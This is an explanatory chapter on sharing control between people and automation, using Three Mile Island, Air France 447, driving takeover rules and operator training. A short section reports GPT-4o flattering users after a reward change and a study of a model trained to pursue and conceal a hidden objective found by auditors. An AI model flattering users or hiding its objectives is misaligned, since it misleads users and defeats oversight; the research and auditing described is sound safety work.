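The crash also shows that "on" is too vague to describe a machine that shares control with a driver. The software was engaged, as the driver had told police, but he had also overridden it. A driver who does this might believe that the car will still brake or turn by itself.

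### Choosing an arrangement

Designers can assign final authority separately for each function, and the best starting point is how much time there is to respond. If danger develops within seconds, requiring a human to decide means in practice that nobody does, so the response should be automated, as Bainbridge advises, though the person can still have a way to stop it. With several minutes, as in the reactor, the person can decide. Designers have to test how long people need to take over, since the 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer relies on assumptions.

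Designers then have to consider how reliable the machine will be outside its design rules. Ordinary testing reveals little about this, so they can ask which single fault would make the machine act wrongly and also confuse the person who has to stop it. Comparing two sensors protects against one failing alone, but the frozen sensors on the Lufthansa flight agreed with each other. Where nobody can estimate the machine's reliability, limiting how much it can do, as the redesign of MCAS did, is safer than relying on a person to overrule it. Anthropic places a similar limit on Claude, whose judgement people can't yet fully check, by asking it not to undermine human oversight however confident it is.

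A wrong intervention by the machine may do very little harm or as much as the accident it is meant to prevent. Braking by mistake on an empty road does no harm, but blocking a swerve could kill the driver. The more often people have good reasons to exceed a limit, the stronger the case for soft protection. Designers should consider people's wrong actions in the same way, including unintended ones.

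An override should be quick to use deliberately and hard to trigger by accident. It should stay in force until the person ends it, unlike the trim switch on the original 737 MAX. It should also let people take back one function without taking back everything, which Autoland did not allow with its radio. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that displays show which mode the machine is in, what it will do in that mode and what will make it change modes. They also recommend showing the machine's interpretation of the situation alongside other information about the situation, so that people can notice mistakes the machine has not detected. Anyone else who needs to know who is in control, such as the tower controllers in Colorado, needs the same information.

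These considerations favour soft protection for the reactor. When the operator closes the cooling valve on a hot vessel, the panel could show the level in the vessel and how far the valve has opened over the past half hour, then ask her to confirm. Once she does, the valve should stay closed until she releases it. The panel should clearly show that automatic cooling is off, and the shift supervisor should receive a message. Confirming would take her a few seconds, and she has about eight minutes to spare.

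## Giving operators an understanding of what the system is for

The reactor operator now has the authority to close the cooling valve, and the valve will stay closed. But she still has to think of closing it. Drills teach operators which action goes with which reading, and hers have all taught her that a hot vessel needs more cooling. On the night of the leak, she has to judge an action that no drill or procedure included. If she knows the system's goals, she can ask whether the action would help to keep the vessel intact. Closing the valve would help, whereas more water would add heat.

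To apply the test, the operator also has to understand the plant well enough to predict what an action will do, and she needs readings that show the plant's current state. An operator who knows the goal but is wrong about how the plant works or what state it is in can apply the test carefully and still get the wrong answer.

Understanding what the system is for matters because plans often fall short. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, cite a field study of technicians who worked with a diagnostic computer program. In 78 percent of cases, the correct way to solve the problem differed from the planned way. They also cite research on nuclear plants that found that some operators wrongly kept following a rule after circumstances had changed, while others improvised without the knowledge they needed.

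### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water while its operators restricted the pumps that would have replaced it. The official inquiry, the President's Commission on the Accident at TMI, reconstructed the night almost minute by minute.

In this type of reactor, high pressure keeps the water around the core from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser controls the pressure. It normally holds 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam above it. The operators used its water level to judge how much water the whole system contained.

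Just after 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators normally carry heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's water warmed and its pressure rose. A relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened, as it should. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped and ended the chain reaction, but radioactive decay still produced about 6 percent of the earlier heat. The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut.

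Two minutes into the accident, with the pressure falling, emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons a minute. The water level in the pressuriser kept rising. The operators had been trained never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because pressure is hard to control without a cushion of steam and the equipment may be damaged. So about two and a half minutes after the pumps started, the operator Edward Frederick shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew then began draining water from the system.

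At first the level rose because the pumps were adding water faster than the valve released it, and because the water was expanding as it warmed. After about five and a half minutes, water in the reactor began to boil. Let *V* be the volume of the whole system, *P* the volume of steam in the pressuriser and *S* the volume of steam everywhere else. The volume of liquid water is

*W* = *V* − *P* − *S*

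The level gauge shows only *P*, the volume of steam in the pressuriser. In normal operation there is no steam in the reactor (*S* = 0), so a higher level means more water. When water in the reactor boils, the steam pushes water up into the pressuriser, and the level rises while the total amount of water, *W*, falls. Suppose the system's total volume is 12,000 cubic feet. With the normal 700 cubic feet of steam in the pressuriser, it holds 12,000 − 700 = 11,300 cubic feet of water. If 3,000 cubic feet of steam forms in the reactor and the steam in the pressuriser shrinks to 200, only 8,800 cubic feet of water remain, but the gauge reads higher.

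The crew had other evidence of a leak. Under one procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below the relief valve indicated that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the operators were used to a hot pipe. At 4:11 an alarm signalled water collecting at the bottom of the containment building. After 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps shook violently because they were pumping steam along with the water. The operators followed their training and switched off the pumps to protect them, which ended the forced flow through the core.

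More than 100 alarms had sounded within minutes. Operator Craig Faust recalled wanting to throw the alarm panel away: "It wasn't giving us any useful information." The crew had also discovered that closed valves were keeping emergency water from the steam generators. Opening them after eight minutes made no significant difference to the outcome, but the discovery distracted the crew from the real problem.

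At 6:22 somebody closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. The Commission could not establish whose idea it was. A representative of the reactor's manufacturer had asked about the valve by telephone, but Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift. He also testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. Nobody restored the emergency injection for nearly another hour, and by 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core was above the water. The Commission concluded that if the operators had left the emergency pumps on, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience to the company.

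The rule against filling the system protects the cooling equipment, which is there to keep water over the core. The operators followed the rule at the expense of that purpose. Reminding them of the purpose might not have helped, since they surely knew that the core had to stay covered. They believed it was covered because nobody had taught them when the level gauge stops showing how much water is in the system.

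In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan defends the Three Mile Island operators on the grounds that they followed their training. He was shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, when the same sequence began there after a steam generator lost its water supply and a relief valve stayed open. The plant was running at low power, his crew found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the core was unharmed. The Commission called the operators' actions the major cause of the Three Mile Island accident, but it also held their training partly responsible for turning a minor event into a serious one. Because the same symptoms had misled Derivan's crew eighteen months earlier, the training deserves more of the blame than the individual operators.

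### Procedures that protect functions

Before the accident, a crew had to identify the fault to choose an emergency procedure. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, points out that even a correct diagnosis did not help much if the equipment the procedure called for was broken. NRC's *Task HF4*, part of the American regulator's reforms, introduced the aim that operators should be able to control a disturbance without first diagnosing the event that caused it. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, adds that operators should not have to rely on memorised responses in a complicated event.

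The new procedures are based on what the plant has to keep doing. Corcoran, Porter and colleagues (1981), in *The Critical Safety Functions and Plant Operation*, defined a safety function as a group of actions that prevent the core from melting or minimise the release of radiation. They proposed that operators use these functions as a hierarchy of protection. Plants built by Westinghouse, an American manufacturer, adopted six, in this order of priority:

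| Function | What the crew checks |
|---|---|
| Subcriticality | The chain reaction has stopped |
| Core cooling | The water leaving the core is not too hot |
| Heat sink | The steam generators can carry heat away |
| Integrity | The reactor vessel is not cooling too fast under high pressure |
| Containment | Pressure and radiation inside the building are within limits |
| Inventory | The system holds the right amount of water |

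The crew goes through a short chart of yes-or-no questions for each function. If an answer shows a serious threat to that function, they switch from their current procedure to the one that restores it.

One of the most useful checks is how far the water is from boiling. If *T* is its temperature and *T*ₛ(*p*) is the temperature at which water boils at pressure *p*, the margin is

*M* = *T*ₛ(*p*) − *T*

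At the normal pressure of Three Mile Island's reactor, 2,155 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 646°F, so water at 580°F has a margin to boiling, *M*, of 66 degrees. If the pressure falls to 1,300 pounds per square inch, the boiling point drops to about 577°F and the same water boils. An operator watching *M* would have known that the core was in danger without knowing about the valve. The remedy would have been to add water, as it would if a pipe had broken instead. *Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737*, Eisenhut's letter sending the regulator's requirements to the operating companies, covered both the upgraded procedures and a new display of the main safety readings.

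Crews still need to identify the fault in some accidents. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a review of the new approach, judged it potentially effective but raised the concern that different accidents can share symptoms when a crew attends to only a few functions. For example, a broken pipe and a burst tube in a steam generator both drain water from the reactor. Injecting water makes up for either loss, but with a burst tube it also pushes radioactive water into the steam system, so the crew has to isolate that generator and lower the pressure. Westinghouse plants therefore kept procedures for particular events alongside those for restoring functions.

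In Rasmussen's terms, a function-based procedure is still a rule. It works for causes that nobody foresaw, as long as the damage shows up in one of the listed functions and working equipment can restore that function. Otherwise, the crew has to reason from how the plant itself works.

### The abstraction hierarchy

Rasmussen's *abstraction hierarchy* describes a plant at five levels, from its purpose down to its hardware. The table applies it to the invented reactor.

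| Level | What it describes | In the invented reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Make the product and keep the vessel intact |
| Abstract function | The balances that must hold | Water entering the coil equals water leaving it; the coil removes as much heat as the reaction gives off |
| Generalised function | The processes at work | Reacting, cooling, stirring |
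| Physical function | What each component does and its present state | The valve is 55 percent open; the stirrer is turning |
| Physical form | Where the parts are and what they look like | The coil is inside the vessel, under the liquid, where nobody can inspect it |

The entries above any item in the table explain why it is there, and the entries below show how the plant achieves it. For example, the valve is open to cool the vessel, and cooling keeps the heat in balance so that the vessel stays intact. An operator who starts at the top, with the goal of protecting the vessel, can look for other ways to restore the balance, such as injecting the chemical that stops the reaction.

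On the night of the leak, everything at the level of physical function looks normal. The valve opens when the controller tells it to, and the stirrer turns. The trouble is visible one step below the purpose, in the water balance. If *F*ᵢₙ is the flow into the coil and *F*ₒᵤₜ the flow out, the leak is

*L* = *F*ᵢₙ − *F*ₒᵤₜ

If 100 litres a minute go into a coil inside a vessel and only 92 come out, the other eight are probably leaking into the vessel. The operator can see that something is wrong without having heard of a cracked coil.

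In *Ecological Interface Design* (1992), Vicente and Rasmussen turned the hierarchy into a method for designing displays. They divided events into those that are familiar, those that are unfamiliar but anticipated by designers, and those that nobody anticipated. Designers can't draw a display for a fault they haven't thought of, but they can show the balances and limits that hold when the plant is working normally, and many faults will disturb at least one of these.

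A conventional panel would show the reactor operator the two flows as separate numbers, if it showed both, and she would have to subtract one from the other herself. An ecological display could draw them as two horizontal bars, one above the other, with a line joining their right-hand ends. The line is vertical when the flows match and slants when water is being lost. She could see the slant at a glance and then use the levels of the hierarchy to work out what it means.

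Such a display needs more instruments than simple control does. The controller in the example uses only a thermometer, but the water balance needs a flowmeter at each end of the coil. A faulty outlet meter would also look the same as a leak, so the operator would still have to check the level in the vessel.

### Trying the displays on people

Much of the early evidence comes from DURESS, a computer simulation of two heated water tanks. Its user sets pumps, valves and heaters to keep both tanks at the right temperature while meeting a changing demand for water. Vicente's doctoral thesis, *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, found no earlier experiment that compared a display based on the hierarchy with any other kind. He compared a display that showed only the state of the components with one that also showed the balances and purposes. People diagnosed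 faults better with the second display.

Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente followed this with an unusually long experiment, published in the late 1990s. Six people ran the simulation almost every working day for six months, three with each display. The groups were about equally fast on average, but the people who saw only the components occasionally took more than twice their usual time, even after five and a half months of practice. The people with the fuller display generally handled faults better, though someone who used it without thinking about the feedback could end up with shallow knowledge and perform no better than the other group. Three people per group are too few to estimate the size of any benefit, and the two simulated water tanks are much simpler than a power station.

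Burns, Skraaning and colleagues (2008) tested ecological displays with six crews of licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. Each crew used traditional displays, more modern ones designed around the user, and ecological ones. The plant's procedures covered the events in some scenarios but not in others. Burns and colleagues measured how well the operators understood the state of the plant, both while detecting the problem and while dealing with it.

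The ecological displays improved operators' understanding in the scenarios without procedures, mainly during detection. When procedures existed, the displays gave no consistent advantage, and their users did worse on some individual measures. This fits the theory, which is about unanticipated events. A company that tests a new display only on its standard drills may therefore see no benefit and reject it. Burns and colleagues concluded that designers still had to work out how to combine such displays with procedures. Better understanding during detection also does not guarantee a better outcome, which depends on what the crew then does.

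### Teaching how a device works

A company can also teach this knowledge in training. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1984) taught people to work a small control panel with switches, buttons and lights. One group learned the operating procedures by rote. The other group first learned a fictional account of how the panel worked, in which power flowed through a chain of components in a spaceship weapon, and then had the same training in the procedures.

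People who knew how the device worked learned the procedures 28 percent faster than those who learned by rote, and remembered more of them a week later. When a procedure contained unnecessary steps, they took the shortcut 40 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the rote group. In a second experiment, people who knew how the device worked could also infer the procedures much more easily without being taught them.

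A third experiment separated the parts of the explanation and found that the useful part was how the components and controls were connected. The story about the spaceship, the descriptions of the components and the general principles of power flow contributed little. People benefited when they could work out exactly which switch to use, and they could not do this from a statement of what the device was for.

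An experiment that Morris and Rouse published in 1985 supports the same conclusion. People who had studied the principles behind a simulated process plant handled unfamiliar failures no better than people who had not. A lecture on heat transfer would therefore help the reactor operator less than tracing the water from the valve through the coil and asking at each point what would happen if it escaped there.

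### Commander's intent

Armies have tried harder than most organisations to explain the purpose of their orders. A US Army commander's orders include a statement of *intent*, which explains what the operation has to achieve so that subordinates can adapt when the plan fails. Shattuck and Woods tested whether these statements work.

Four battalion commanders and their staffs each wrote orders for a simulated battle, including a statement of intent, and issued them to four company commanders. An investigator then invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, something blocked a company from carrying out its mission, but the company could still serve the battalion's larger purpose. In the other, the company succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they would expect their subordinates to do. The company commanders, without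 hearing those answers, thought aloud about what they would do.

This produced 32 decisions (4 × 4 × 2). The battalion commanders judged that 17 of them, or 53 percent, matched their intent. In three of these, the company commander had misread the situation and arrived at the same answer by chance. In another three, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. Excluding these six leaves 11 matches out of 32, or 34 percent.

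The successful company commanders began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the statement of intent and the procedures, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. The unsuccessful commanders generally did not mention the intent. Some made tactical errors, such as ordering a move that could not be finished in time, and some wanted more information before acting. Others kept to their assigned mission even when an event nearby had put the larger purpose at risk. Longer service under the same commander did not seem to help.

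The 34 percent figure does not show how much the statements of intent helped, because Shattuck and Woods had no comparison group that received orders without them. The statements may have helped considerably even though most decisions did not match the commander's. A matching decision was also not necessarily a good one, since the commander could be wrong. But these were professional soldiers in an organisation that teaches the subject, and a chemical company that posts its goals on the control-room wall should not expect to do better.

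The commanders' statements were part of the problem. Under Army doctrine, commanders should state the result they want, but many also prescribed a detailed plan for achieving it. When an unexpected event made the plan unworkable, the statement contained no further guidance. Shattuck and Woods recommend describing the result and the limits within which subordinates may choose how to achieve it.

Telling people only what result to achieve can also fail. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his brigades their targets and almost complete freedom in reaching them. One brigade stood by while two others fought for an objective, and Dayan later regretted the lack of central control. A useful statement for the reactor would therefore also cover priorities and coordination: "Keep the vessel intact, even if we lose the batch. Stop the water if it may be getting into the vessel,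 and tell the supervisor, because the next unit shares the supply."

Managers can check beforehand whether people have understood such a statement. Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, used a simulated police task in which people ranked possible courses of action. The more closely a subordinate's ranking matched the leader's, the better the two shared an interpretation. With *n* actions, and *d* the difference between the two ranks given to each one, a standard measure of agreement is

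ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If a manager ranks five responses to a leak 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the operator ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Despite this high score, the two disagree about what to do first. The measure treats every swap of neighbouring ranks alike, so a manager should also look at which action came first. Winner and colleagues found that interpretations agreed better when the leader's values were explicit.

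### Wrong models, competing goals and cost

Knowing what a system is for does little good if operators misunderstand how it works. Frederick had an explanation for the rising level that supported cutting the injection. Training should therefore cover the conditions that make a familiar reading misleading. A trainer can ask operators what else would produce the same reading and run that case in a simulator.

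Goals can also conflict, since the reactor has to make a product as well as stay intact, and closing the valve probably ruins the batch. If managers have only ever criticised operators for lost batches, the operator may wait to close it until they are certain. The American Part 53 rule requires a nuclear company to write down its plant's goals, but a list doesn't show operators which to put first when two goals conflict. Managers can tell operators in advance which doubts justify stopping, such as any unexplained flow of water into the coil. Always putting safety first would not work, because a plant that shut down at every doubtful reading would rarely run.

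When a plant keeps producing despite a warning sign, operators can come to discount that sign long before an emergency. At Three Mile Island, one procedure called for closing the backup valve when the drain pipe reached 130°F. The plant had been running with the pipe hotter than that, so on the night of the accident the crew gave little weight to a high temperature.

Teaching this sort of understanding takes longer than teaching a procedure. Kieras and Bovair found a 28 percent reduction in the time spent on the procedures, but that figure leaves out the time people first spent learning how the device worked. The extra time may not be worth it for a simple machine that can always stop safely. Bainbridge's complaint about training people to follow instructions and then relying on their intelligence applies most strongly to systems that can't stop, so a company should spend the money on teaching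 the operators of those systems.

### Knowing what an AI system optimises

The engineers who built the reactor's controller could tell the operator its exact goal, which is to hold a temperature. But developers train many AI systems by rewarding whatever scores well on some measure, and the system may learn a goal slightly different from both the measure and the purpose behind it. Researchers have rarely tested whether operators know what these systems optimise. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about developers and specialists, who ought to find this easier to work out than operators do.

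In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. It withdrew the update within days and explained that a new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the training that kept flattery in check. The people who chose the reward had not foreseen what the model would learn from it. Standard evaluations and a trial with users had looked good, and the company released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

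In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring programs used in training would favour, including odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this aim. Four teams of researchers then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

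One team's failure doesn't prove that the task is impossible from outside, and a deliberately planted objective may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. But most companies that use AI models from outside suppliers are in the fourth team's position. One possible reason Waymo gave for its self-driving taxis entering closed freeway lanes in 2026 was that the software had given more weight to avoiding other hazards. A passenger or remote assistant could not have seen that weighting.

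An operator who doesn't know what an AI system optimises can still judge its actions against the goal. She will do this better if the supplier tells her which measure it used to train the system and where that measure departs from the goal. For example, if the developers of a learned controller for the reactor had rewarded it for keeping the temperature steady, she would need to know that they had not rewarded it for keeping water out of the vessel.

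## Allowing enough time and practice to take over, and testing it

An operator can understand the plant, have the authority to act and still run out of time. Designers can check for this with a *time budget*, which compares the time available with the time the operator needs.

### Drawing up a time budget

Let *T* be the time available, from the first sign an operator could notice to the last moment at which acting still prevents the harm. The operator has to notice the sign (*t*₁), work out what is wrong (*t*₂), decide what to do (*t*₃) and do it (*t*₄). The margin is

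*M* = *T* − (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄)

In the invented reactor, the valve-position alarm leaves 15 minutes to act. If the operator needs one minute to notice the alarm, four to find the leak, one to decide and one to close the valve, the margin is 15 − 7 = 8 minutes.

Whether an eight-minute margin is enough depends on what mistakes the operator could make. In guidance on actions that nuclear companies rely on their operators to perform, NRC (2016) accepts a margin equal to the longest time an operator would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. If the reactor operator first attributed the alarm to ordinary warming and watched the temperature for ten minutes before looking for another cause, eight minutes would not be enough. An alarm that sounded when the valve was 9 points more open than usual, instead of 15, would come two minutes earlier and raise the margin to ten minutes,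 but it would also cause more false alarms.

Engineers can calculate *T* from the physics of the fault, but the other four times depend on people. The NRC wants companies' estimates to account for walking, telephoning and working conditions, and to assume the smallest crew the plant is allowed to run with. It warns that experts' estimates are prone to bias. When the margin is under 30 minutes, its reviewers look more closely and expect at least two methods of checking the estimate. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would immediately counter an unwanted stabiliser movement, which allowed almost no time for noticing and diagnosing it.

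The NRC's method covers only operator actions specified in a written procedure. In an anomalous situation there may be no such procedure, and nobody can say in advance how long the diagnosis will take. A designer who wants to leave time for anomalies therefore can't calculate *T* precisely, and has to make the plant stay safe without operator action for longer than the foreseen faults require.

### Thirty minutes in a nuclear plant, ten seconds in a car

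British nuclear inspectors apply a general rule of this kind. Under the current guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a plant should stay safe without human action for about 30 minutes after its instruments show that a safety system is required. ONR reasons that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation, so the plant should not depend on them then. The 30-minute figure did not come from measuring how long operators take.

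Under the rule, the design should also prevent operators from switching off a correctly working safety system during the half hour while a signal still calls for it. At Three Mile Island, the crew cut the emergency injection about two and a half minutes after the pumps started. A plant that followed the British guide would have kept injecting for as long as the signal lasted. Because the crew cannot override this protection, a false signal could keep a system running when they have good reason to stop it.

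ONR lets companies argue for a shorter time where the job is simple. A crane driver, for example, is already controlling the load, gets a clear signal and only has to stop the crane. For work out in the plant, ONR notes that the IAEA suggests 60 minutes. In the United States, the industry standard ANS-58.8 gives minimum times that a plant's design must provide before a safety analysis can rely on an operator's action, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. The NRC accepts how the standard breaks an action into steps, but warns that the standard's times come from validation on analogue controls and may be inaccurate for the regulator's purposes. The NRC identified the need for a time criterion in 1978, according to its *Item B-17*, but its 2016 guidance sets no time after which an operator's action needs no evaluation.

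The corresponding rule for cars is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, at up to 130 km/h, without further input from the driver. When the car can't continue, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a safe stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres a second, it covers 361 metres in that time. The regulation normally limits braking during the stop to 4 metres per second squared, so stopping takes at least another

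36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

In all, an unattended car travels about 524 metres and takes 19 seconds to stop.

| | British nuclear guide | UN Regulation No. 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | About 30 minutes | At least 10 seconds before a safe stop begins |
| Clock starts | When the operator can see that a safety system is required | When the car asks the driver to take over |
| Meanwhile | Automatic systems protect the plant | The car keeps driving |
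| Exception | A company justifies a shorter time | After a severe failure, the stop may begin at once |

The thirty-minute and ten-second rules both specify how long the automation must manage alone, though the car, unlike many plants, can end the episode by stopping. The car is weakest when a hazard leaves it less than ten seconds. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the takeover request early enough to stop before getting there. For road works or a load falling off a truck, it issues the request when it detects them. A load that lands 100 metres ahead is less than three seconds away at 130 km/h, so the car has to brake or swerve by itself.

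The regulation also requires the car to check that its driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or head movements. Britain still approves lane-keeping cars under Regulation 157, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* (updated May 2026). UNECE adopted a separate regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer whose design still needs a person at some point will therefore have to justify how much time it gives that person to take over.

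### Taking the wheel and understanding the road

Drivers usually get their hands back on the wheel quickly. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual conditions ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking at another task, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. This practice effect suggests that experiments with repeated takeovers make drivers look quicker than they would be on the road, where a request may come after months without one.

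An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take to resume control, and they matter most when deciding how much time to allow. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 people took between about two and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. Some of them might have hurried in an emergency, but a designer can't count on that.

Regaining an understanding of the traffic takes longer. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judge their speeds. People placed the cars more accurately the longer they watched, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. In a simulator study, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering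 after the automation switched off.

Ten seconds is therefore enough for most drivers to take the wheel and perhaps to learn where the other cars are. It is probably not enough to judge how fast those cars are approaching, which a driver must know before changing lanes. A driver who takes over after four seconds meets the regulation, because it requires signs of attention but can't test what the driver has understood. So designers who measure takeover by the first touch of the wheel or brake will underestimate *t*₂.

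These drivers knew that they had to take over. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, describe a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning. Each person drove twice. On one drive they read out messages on signs above the road, which kept their eyes up. On the other they also searched for arrows on a screen near the gear lever. When they had the screen task as well, they took control later and strayed out of their lane significantly more often. Their eyes also moved more erratically, presumably because they were looking for information on both the road and the dashboard. Regulation 157 requires the car to shut down entertainment on its own screens when it requests a takeover, but the car makes no request if it doesn't detect the failure.

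*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) examined the same problem across 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a task, people performed better in routine operation and had less work to do, but when it failed, they performed worse and knew less about the situation. These losses were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions, as the reactor's controller does.

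Jamieson and Skraaning later looked for this trade-off among professional operators in a nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of it. The disagreement is partly about whether results from simplified laboratory tasks apply to trained crews with good displays and procedures. A company can't settle that from the literature, but it can find out how its own crews perform when its automation fails.

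### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, and two co-pilots were flying. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers rejected the inconsistent readings, and the autopilot switched off, followed by the automatic throttle.

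The crew took over an aircraft in steady cruise that had begun to roll slightly in turbulence. The flight computers had also switched to a mode without the usual hard protection against stalling, and the controls need a light touch at that altitude. The crew could have held a suitable pitch and engine power and waited. The readings on the captain's side were wrong for only 29 seconds, and those on the other side for about a minute at most.

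One co-pilot announced almost at once that he had the controls. While correcting the roll, he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and lost speed. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was stalling. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

Messages on the screen listed the functions that had been lost but did not identify the loss of airspeed readings as the cause. The flight director, a pair of bars that guides the pilot's steering, disappeared and returned several times, and at times it directed the pilot to raise the nose. No instrument showed the angle between the wing and the airflow, which determines whether an aircraft stalls. When the measured speed became very low, the computers treated the angle readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It sounded again when the co-pilot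 lowered the nose, which was the correct response to a stall. The captain returned after about a minute and a half, but none of the three recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died.

In its final report in 2012, the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. It recommended such training, including for stalls, and wanted instructors to build surprise into simulator sessions. It also asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, and to review how flight directors reappear and how the stall warning works at very low speeds. It also made a recommendation about who leads when the captain is resting.

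The crew took back the controls within seconds but had less than a minute to work out what was happening before the aircraft stalled. They then had a few more minutes to recover, with misleading cues. The BEA also studied more than a dozen similar losses of airspeed data on other flights, and those crews had kept control. A crew could therefore survive the handover, but only if they did very little while they were still confused. A designer can make that more likely by having the system state the cause when it hands over control, for example "Airspeed unreliable. Hold pitch and power."

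### Practice for emergencies nobody has announced

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, but often in the same few forms. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator on stalls, wind shear and engine failure at take-off. When the events occurred as they do in training, the pilots responded promptly and similarly. When the same events occurred unexpectedly, their responses were slower, less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot. Part of what the pilots had learned was apparently when to expect each event, which they couldn't know in a real emergency.

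Some flying skills also fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots who kept following the flight while the automation was flying did better at these tasks than those whose minds wandered.

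This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected the fine timing of manual control to fade. Pilots' movements may be unusually durable because pilots fly by hand for many hours before they use much automation. A plant operator who has never run the process manually has no such skill to retain. But for people who once had the skill, the study suggests spending limited practice time on diagnosis and on following what the automation is doing, rather than on steering by hand with every display working, which needs practice least.

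In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) tested a remedy for predictable training. One group of pilots practised handling faults in a simulator in a predictable order, while the other practised varied faults without knowing what was coming. The second group then coped better with a problem designed to surprise them. The groups were small and the test was another simulator session, so the study can't show how long the benefit lasts or how much of it would carry over to a real emergency. But varying the scenarios takes instructors little effort, so modest evidence is easier to accept.

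People also need practice with automation that makes mistakes. In a laboratory process-control task, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 participants a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw it make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it might. Those who had seen it fail checked its later advice more thoroughly, but most participants still checked less than they should have.

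The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* sets out what nuclear operators should learn about failing automation: why the control system might degrade, how to recognise this from the control room, how to compensate, how to move smoothly to backup equipment and how their own roles change when they do. The NRC also wants training to remove old decision rules that no longer suit the design. For the reactor operator, that means unlearning the rule that a hot vessel always needs more cooling.

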